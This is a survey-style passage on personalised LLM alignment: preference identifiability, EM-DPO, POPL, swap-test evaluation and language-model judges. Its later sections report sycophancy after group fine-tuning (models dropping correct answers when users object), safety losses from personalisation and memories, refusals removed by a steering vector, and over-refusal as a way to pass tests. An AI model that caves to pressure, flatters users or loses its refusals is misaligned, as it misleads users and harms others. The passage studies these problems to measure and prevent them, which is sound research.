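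According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward, even with Bradley–Terry noise, which lets the data partly reflect the strength of people's preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average by also recording how long each anonymous choice took, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. But when the answers are long, people may spend much of that time just reading.

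This problem matters less for personalisation than for a shared model, because when each person has their own policy, nobody has to weigh one person's strong preference against another's weak one. But it still affects the default policy that new users get, and any expert whose reward model was trained on many people's pooled choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They also compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the response explains. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The method therefore detected the hidden difference in criteria without knowing which annotators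 had judged what. A low r² alone does not justify training experts, because randomness in annotators' choices lowers it too.

Comparisons also cannot determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying all the average scores and spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The scaling does not affect r², which is a ratio. The paper proves that, under its Gaussian model, two absolute judgements per response, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent, are enough to determine both the average scores and the spreads.

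### Binary and ternary comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that a developer cannot work out which types of people a population contains if each person makes only one choice between two responses. The paper assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that the weights b differ between people, and that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

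Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have weights b and the other half have the opposite weights, −b. If s is the difference in reward between two responses for someone with weights b, the share of people who choose the first response is

½·σ(s) + ½·σ(−s) = ½,

because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). This holds for every pair of responses, so the population looks just like one in which nobody cares.

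Uneven splits have the same problem. If 60% of people want formal answers and 40% want informal ones just as strongly, votes on every pair of answers split the same way as in a population where 20% want formal answers and 80% don't care. A formality expert and an informality expert would help everybody in the first population but only a fifth of the second.

Adding a third option changes this. Suppose the formal, neutral and informal answers have formality scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each person's weight on formality is either 2 or −2. The table shows how often people would choose each answer when offered all three.

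| Answer | Half want formal, half want informal | Nobody cares |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 44% | 33% |
| Neutral | 12% | 33% |
| Informal | 44% | 33% |

Few people in the divided population choose the neutral answer, because almost everyone likes one of the others better. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that makes this general. With unlimited users, one choice each from three or more responses determines the whole distribution of weights, provided that:

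- the responses' features vary freely in every direction around zero
- people's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

The independence condition is likely to fail for ordinary usage logs because people write their own prompts, so a lawyer and a teenager will see different responses as well as prefer different ones. The theorem also depends on the noise assumption. People who all choose at random, but tend to avoid the middle of three options, could produce the same 44%, 12% and 44%. Asking people twice doesn't depend on this assumption.

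One person's binary choices can also determine that person's weights, but only with at least as many independent comparisons as there are features. The proof uses the person's exact choice probabilities, which the developer cannot learn from one answer per pair.

Chidambaram and colleagues introduce EM-DPO to find the types in practice. It starts with several copies of the model, one for each type, and repeats two steps. First it estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each copy predicts their choices. Then it trains every copy with DPO, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to that copy's type.

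The test used simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. The table shows how often the best-matching model agreed with each personality's choices.

| Training | Personality 1 (%) | Its opposite (%) | Personality 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
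| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| A DPO model for each known personality | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. But a choice among three also gives more information than a choice between two, so the theorem may not explain the whole gain. Knowing the personalities helped much more, although those models also had plenty of data.

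*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "ternary" in another sense, for comparisons of two responses that can end in a win, a loss or a tie. Ties show who has no preference, but the theorem about choices among three responses does not cover such data.

### What disagreement means

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study a single comparison without assuming any reward model. Each annotator has a stable type. When asked about a pair, they prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no strict preference, with probabilities that depend on their type. Let m be a person's probability of preferring the first response minus their probability of preferring the second. Three numbers then describe the population:

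- μ, the average of m, is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m between people, is the persistent disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no strict preference.

If the interface forces a choice, people without a preference are assumed to toss a fair coin. The main theorem says that anonymous forced choices determine μ but neither of the other two, unless the choice is unanimous. Every combination that satisfies

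0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits the same data. For a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2. Anything from 0% to 80% of responses could therefore come from people with no preference, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. If two populations have the same μ, any test based on these data will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

Repeated questions determine τ. If D_diff is the probability that two different people disagree, and D_same is the probability that one person gives two different answers, then

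τ = 2·(D_diff − D_same).

This gives τ = 1 for the population divided between brevity and detail, and τ = 0 for the other two populations in the first table. Adding a "no preference" option determines α, but both additions are needed to determine all three numbers. Saravanan and colleagues call this the semantic identifiability frontier.

The result leads to a decision rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should collect better feedback or abstain. If α is low but τ is high, the developer should personalise, and if both are low, treat the disagreement as noise. In simulations, the rule worked reliably only with both repeated questions and a "no preference" option. With forced choices alone, it did little better than chance. The simulated data followed the theorem's assumptions, so the simulations check the mathematics but not whether real annotators meet those assumptions.

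Two of the assumptions may not hold when data is collected. The formula for τ requires a person's two answers to be independent given their type, but people may remember what they chose. If nobody has a preference and half of the people repeat their first answer, 75% of the answers will match and the formula will give τ = 0.5 instead of 0. The coin toss may also be unfair. If 40% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the other 20% have no preference but pick A because it comes first, A will be chosen 60% of the time even though equal numbers prefer A and B.

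A high τ also does not show that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that it could come from a stable difference in how annotators understand the task. Two expert models trained on such data would learn different interpretations of the instructions.

τ also does not show whether a person's preferences are consistent across questions. Suppose people split evenly between short and detailed answers on each of two questions, and each person always makes the same choice when asked the same question again. If the same people want short answers on both questions, two experts can serve everyone. If people's choices on the two questions are independent, two experts can fully suit only half of them. Telling these cases apart requires each person's choices on several questions.

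### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, or which choices came from the same person. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, propose a method for this case, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL). It treats every comparison as a separate objective, which a reward model meets by giving the chosen response the higher score. Instead of one compromise, it looks for a varied set of reward models on the Pareto front:

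1. Create a pool of random candidate reward models.
2. Put the comparisons in random order. Keep only the candidates that get the first comparison right, then of those only the ones that get the second right, and so on. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, skip it.
3. Stop when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. Add a remaining candidate to a new pool, and repeat with new random orders until that pool is full.
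4. Change the new pool's parameters slightly at random and start again from step 2.

Step 2, called lexicase selection, preserves minority preferences. Suppose 60 comparisons favour short answers and 40 favour detailed ones, and the pool contains one candidate for each preference. The first comparison in the order decides which candidate survives, so about 40% of the new pool will favour detail. Ordinary training would produce a single reward model that favours short answers.

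Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is on the Pareto front if the choices contain no noise. This assumption excludes a population that picks at random. Their method, POPL, needs no group labels, but it would still produce two kinds of reward model if the same 60 and 40 comparisons came from people choosing at random, so its output doesn't show whether the groups exist.

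The method also needs some choices from the user, or from people like them, to select a model from the pool. In a simple simulation with two groups, it found a suitable reward model for each group using a set of that group's comparisons 2% the size of the training data. It also worked for both groups in a simulated maze and in robot tasks.

The language-model experiment measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It did not test personalisation. All the methods below learned from the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

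| Method | Preferred the harmful response (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| POPL, average score of the pool | 17.6 | 66.1 |
| POPL, 10th percentile of the pool's scores | 15.0 | 65.7 |
| Distributional preference learning, low percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

POPL found useful variety in the pooled comparisons, though distributional preference learning did slightly better when both used low scores. A developer would still have to train experts or guide decoding with POPL's reward models to personalise a chatbot.

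### What to collect before training experts

The easiest precaution is to keep a pseudonymous annotator identifier with every choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a linear reward model, that reweighting anonymous comparisons can lead to at most one set of identifiable reward parameters, whichever questions the developer asks. Weighting each person's labels separately, which requires identifiers, can reach any weighted average of the population's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even a little information about annotators helps, and that complete feedback from every type of user allows a developer to learn the policy that is best on average.

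The next step is a pilot with repeated questions. Testing every question separately would be expensive. For one question whose τ and α are each 0.1 away from their thresholds, Saravanan and colleagues' bounds for 95% reliability require about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single choices. These bounds are conservative, but few developers could afford to collect even a tenth of that data for every question.

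The formula for τ also holds for averages over many questions. A developer could take 400 questions and have one person answer each question twice and another answer it once. If people contradict themselves on 15% of the questions and disagree with each other on 35%, the average τ is 0.4, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12, and experts are worth considering. If both rates are 35%, there is no sign of persistent disagreement, and the money is better spent on clearer questions or a better general model.

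The repeats should come days later, with the two answers in the opposite order, to reduce the influence of memory and of a habit of picking the first answer. Some questions should include a "no preference" option, and some should offer three responses that differ in the quality of interest. Each person should also answer several different questions, to show whether their preferences carry over across questions. These checks matter for named groups too, since a 60–40 split inside a country or community could have any of the same causes. It remains uncertain how well real data can separate these causes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still treats it as an open question which targets can be identified from sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons.

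If a user explicitly asks for answers under 100 words, the developer doesn't need to know whether other people disagree persistently, or to infer a type from the user's choices, because the instruction states the target. The same is true if a user says they don't care about length. Instructions work for qualities that people can name and judge for themselves. For exact trade-offs, or a style they recognise but can't describe, the developer still needs the user's choices, preferably with a few repeats.

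## Testing whether the personalisation worked

People may prefer a personalised model because it suits them, or because the extra training made it better for everyone. A comparison with the original model can't separate the two, so each user should also judge a model made for somebody else.

### The test procedure

Suppose a developer has merged experts for 40 users. The test has seven steps:

1. Collect new prompts that played no part in training or in choosing coefficients, preferably from the users' own requests.
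2. Answer them with each user's model and with four alternatives: the unmodified model, the unmodified model with the user's preference in its prompt, the uniform merge, and a model trained only on that user's choices.
3. Hide which model wrote which answer, and ask the user to pick one or declare a tie.
4. Put the users in pairs. Both members of a pair compare the same two models, their own and their partner's.
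5. Repeat the comparison with a model made for a randomly assigned target, such as coefficients drawn by lot.
6. Vary the order of the answers, and match their length unless length is part of the preference.
7. Calculate a win rate for each user, then average over users.

Comparing the personalised model with the unmodified model shows whether there is any gain, and comparing it with a prompted model shows whether a written instruction would have been enough. A uniform merge contains the same experts without the personal coefficients, so doing better than it means that the coefficients helped. Comparison with a model trained separately for each user shows how much quality is lost by avoiding that training. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, for example, did better than the uniform merge but worse than models trained on each persona's choices.

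The win rates below are fictional. Each is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which users preferred their own model.

| Own model compared with | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 70% | 64% |
| Unmodified model with the preference in its prompt | 62% | 56% |
| Uniform merge | 51% | 61% |
| Model trained only on the user's choices | 48% | 46% |
| Partner's model | 50% | 66% |
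| Model for a random target | 50% | 65% |

System A's users like another user's model as much as their own, even though System A has better results in the first two rows. Its training improved the answers for everyone, so the developer could give all 40 users the uniform merge. System B improves less over the unmodified model, but its users can tell which model is theirs.

### Choosing the partner and the random target

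Both partners have to judge because one model may be better overall. If Ana and Ben both prefer Ana's model 70% of the time, Ana's model wins 70% of her comparisons and Ben's wins 30% of his. The average win rate for a person's own model is 50%, which correctly shows no personalisation.

When users compare their own model with a partner's, the partners should have different preferences. In a group of 60 users who prefer brevity and 40 who prefer detail, two random members share a preference 52% of the time. If users prefer their own model to one for the opposite preference 80% of the time, and are indifferent between models for the same preference, random pairing lowers the average win rate from 80% to about 64%.

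Partners should also ask about similar subjects, or the test will not separate personal taste from relevant content. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Less Is Personal* for models that receive a user's past records in the prompt. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token. Other people's records on similar content raised it by 0.024, so only about 40% of the gain depended on whose records they were. When they instead replaced the whole profile with another user's, the gain fell to 0.005, which would suggest that nearly 90% of it was personal.

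The random target shows what the procedure achieves without any information about the user. A random target may happen to resemble the real one, so the developer should record how far apart they are. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) did this for participants who received randomly assigned profiles.

### Order, length and sample size

Win rates can also be distorted if judges tend to pick the first answer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, had each comparison judged twice, once with the answers in each order. Human judges may remember their first verdict, so for them it is better to randomise the order across prompts. The study also included prompts that were reworded without adding anything about the user, since any rewording can change a model's answers.

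To match length, the developer can sample several answers from each model and compare those whose lengths are within about 10% of each other. For a user who asked for brevity, a fairer baseline is the unmodified model instructed to keep to the same number of words.

Forty users who each make 25 comparisons produce 1,000 verdicts, but verdicts from one person are not independent. If the users' win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin for their average is about 5 points, compared with 3 if the verdicts were independent. Adding users therefore narrows the margin more than adding prompts for the same users. The developer should also publish the spread of win rates across users, because an average of 60% can include users for whom the model got worse.

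### What reward plots and hypervolume hide

Researchers often judge methods mainly by plots of reward scores or by hypervolume. Neither measure depends on who gets which policy. In the three-answer example, the brevity and detail experts have a hypervolume of 1.467. That number would not change if the developer gave the brevity expert to the readers who want detail and the detail expert to the readers who want brevity.

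Researchers often score a personalised policy with the same reward models they used to train it. If a reward model scores confident wording as helpfulness, training will make the policy's wording more confident, and its helpfulness score will rise even if its answers are no more helpful. A separate reward model is a better check, although it may have the same flaw if it was trained on similar data.

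Reward scales can also change which method looks best. Suppose two methods each produce one policy, and these policies score (10, 1) and (3, 3) on two rewards. With a reference point of (0, 0), their hypervolumes are 10 and 9. If users notice no difference above 5 on the first reward, capping it there changes the hypervolumes to 5 and 9, which reverses the ranking. Choosing where to put such a cap requires people's judgements.

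### Language-model judges and simulated users

Paying people to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. This works well when the model and the people apply the same explicit criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the criteria. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two answers. The judge agreed with their majority in 90% of cases.

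Other comparisons use Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *TwinVoice* (2025), which tests how well models imitate particular people, κ was 0.65 between the judge and annotators and 0.67 between annotators. Agreement was lower in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), where κ with people was 0.40 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between experts. GPT-5.4 tended to approve things that people had rejected.

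In all four studies, the human verdicts came from annotators rather than the person the answer was meant for. The studies show that a language-model judge can replace an outside reader, which is easier than replacing the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a test with real users of a personalised research assistant. Four language-model judges saw the same papers and past actions as the users, but predicted what the users would like no better than always guessing the more common verdict. The test was deliberately hard because it included a liked output in a similar style for every disliked one.

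In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about users from real conversations and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write answers with and without those facts. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. The language models used as judges all gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with one another, so the judges' low correlation partly reflects disagreement between the annotators. The annotators were also not the users themselves, who might have rated the answers higher or lower.

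Several open-weight judges also gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, but these mentions made little difference to the annotators. A developer who optimises for such a judge may end up with a model that keeps reminding people what it knows about them.

Adding another language-model judge doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues asked people and language models which facts about a user should affect an answer. The models agreed with one another (κ = 0.60) much more than with people (κ = 0.30). People considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models considered 40% to 60% relevant.

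Personalising for simulated users is easier than for real ones, because simulated users usually have clear preferences and apply them consistently. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark built on invented personas, acknowledges that they may not capture the complexity of real users. A method may also just learn the habits of the language model that labelled its training data, which may not match people's preferences. In the Personalized Soups experiment, GPT-4 and crowdworkers ranked the methods differently.

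Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, because the developer knows exactly what they want. If a simulated user who prefers short answers gets longer ones, something is broken. Before using a judge to estimate how much real users benefit, the developer should ask some of those users to judge their own pairs of answers, then judge a few of the same pairs again later. The judge should agree with each user about as often as users agree with their own earlier judgements.

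### Losses in safety and reasoning

A model can pass the swap test and still be worse than before at something the users weren't asked about. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets. It mostly tested reward models based on LLaMA-2 7B, so its results are about how a model ranks responses, not the text it would write.

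The methods' performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and a model that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. On Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed about equally. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The separate model captured this user's preferences, the shared personalised model captured them only partly, and the ordinary reward model failed to capture them.

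To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax. Performance changed little after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, but fell substantially after fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets, where personalisation also brought the largest gains.

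Personal preferences may not have caused the loss, because further fine-tuning on narrow data can also make a model forget things. As a control, the developer could fine-tune the same reward model on an equal number of comparisons drawn at random from all users. If that model lost less, the individual preferences would be the more likely cause. If it lost as much, the developer could try mixing safety and reasoning examples into the training data.

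*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) later found safety problems in generated text as well, in assistants that store memories of their users. In most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often when the assistant had memories, even though the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in systems that retrieved detailed memories and least in one that stored more abstract memories. These systems personalise through the context and leave the policy's parameters unchanged, so fixed parameters do not guarantee that safety stays the same.

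### Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues examined whether fitting a model to a group's opinions also changes how readily it agrees with users. They used US survey data to define 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. A language model turned the survey questions into ordinary chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer.

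They conditioned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on each group in three ways. The simplest put a line about the user's group in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a LoRA adapter on replies that argued for the group's most common answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained an adapter to prefer those replies to ones arguing for other answers. This gave 156 conditioned models. They compared each one with its unconditioned base model.

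They checked the intended effect with a form of swap test. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, they measured how often a group's own model chose that group's answer and how often another group's model did. The second column, an average calculated from the paper's results, covers all the test questions.

| Conditioning | Chose the group's most common answer, all questions | Own group's model, where groups differ | Another group's model, where groups differ |
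|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 41% | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 45% | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 47% | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO therefore taught the models something specific to each group, but some groups gained more than others. Agreement with Democrats' most common answers rose from 40% to 53%, and agreement with Republicans' rose from 35% to 42%. The models were already closer to Democrats' answers before training, and DPO widened the gap, although both groups had the same questions and the same number of training pairs.

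To measure side effects, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used prompts that did not mention the user's group. One set contained 200 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how much it validated the writer, how indirect it was, and how far it accepted the writer's account. Two sets of factual questions tested whether the model being studied became less accurate when the user suggested an answer, and whether it abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if it was sure.

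With DPO, validation rose for the Democrat models on three of the four base models and fell for the Republican models on all four. The final scores averaged 2.93 for the Democrat models and 2.66 for the Republican models. When challenged, the Democrat models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions, less often than their base models did. The Republican models did so on about 13% and were no more resistant than their base models. Among the education groups, validation rose with education level.

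SFT had larger effects on style. It made replies more direct in all 52 models, by more than one point on the five-point scale, and less validating in 81% of them. But nearly all the models became more accepting of the author's account. When users suggested wrong answers or doubted right ones, the models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy after SFT, 5.1 after DPO and 4.1 with the group named in the prompt. DPO also matched the groups' opinions better than SFT in 83% of the paired comparisons.

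A single sycophancy score can't summarise these changes, because the Democrat models became more validating but less accepting of the author's account, and averaging the two would hide both. Validation also isn't always a fault, since a reply can be warm while telling someone they were wrong. Similarly, a model trained on a group's opinions about family duties may judge a family dispute differently because of those opinions, not because it has become more sycophantic.

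### Why a pseudo-group control is still needed

The comparison with each base model shows that conditioning changed behaviour, but not that the group's values caused the change. The training sets also differ in how far their answers are from what the base model would say and in how strongly the group's members agree. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the group labels in their analysis and found that differences between groups in validation and in the two measures of response to a challenge were larger than chance would explain. However, all four base models learned from the same training set for each group, so an accidental feature of that set, such as warmer wording in the replies, could affect all four. The researchers also trained each adapter only once, so repeated training might give different results.

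They suggest building a pseudo-group from randomly chosen respondents, but did not run this control. Large random groups, however, will usually have the same most common answer, leaving few questions on which to train different models. Another option is to toss a coin for each political question to decide which pseudo-group gets the Democrats' answer and which gets the Republicans'. The questions, replies and amount of training stay the same, but neither set of answers represents a real party. If several such pairs of models differ in validation by about as much as the real pair, political values are a poor explanation for the real pair's difference. A much smaller difference between the pseudo-group models would support the view that the content of the parties' opinions matters.

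### What should stay the same for every user

Users can safely choose the length, tone, examples and technical level of an answer, since they can see the effect and change it back. Factual content is less safe to personalise, because someone who prefers answers that confirm their beliefs may rate a model highly while it misleads them. Their satisfaction is therefore not evidence that the setting suits them. *TriAlign* (2026) aims to keep universal truths consistent across personalised models. The developer should also prevent personalisation from changing the model's refusal to help seriously harm others, its protection of other people's private information, and its readiness to keep a correct answer when the user objects.

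The best argument for wide user control is that somebody's preferences decide the defaults anyway. Dong and colleagues point out that a fairly small group of researchers and organisations currently sets the targets, and that personalisation could make this more democratic. Broad restrictions can also mean designing for an average user again, which personalisation was meant to avoid. A novelist may need violent scenes, and a patient may want a blunt prognosis, and the user is usually a better judge of such needs than the developer.

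The same paper warns of filter bubbles, stronger biases and political polarisation. Wide control is hardest to defend when it harms other people, because they never agreed to the user's settings. There are also technical risks, since a negative weight on a safety expert made answers more harmful and a steering vector removed most of a model's refusals. Users may cause such effects unintentionally, since even harmless memories led to losses.

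These arguments conflict most over politics and values. A reasonable compromise is to let users ask for the strongest case for a view, or for an answer from a particular moral or religious perspective, without letting the setting change what the model reports as established fact. People will disagree about which facts are established, so the developer should publish the list of fixed behaviours and let users challenge it. If the rules were hidden, users would struggle to tell them from the developer's own bias.

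Behaviours that must stay fixed for all users should not be among the rewards that users can weight, because a weighted sum lets gains on other rewards make up for losses on these. The developer should test the fixed behaviours at the most extreme permitted settings and on a random sample of users' models, using factual questions, pressure to change correct answers, and harmful requests. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing too much. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for minor factual errors, but not for instructions that could get someone killed.
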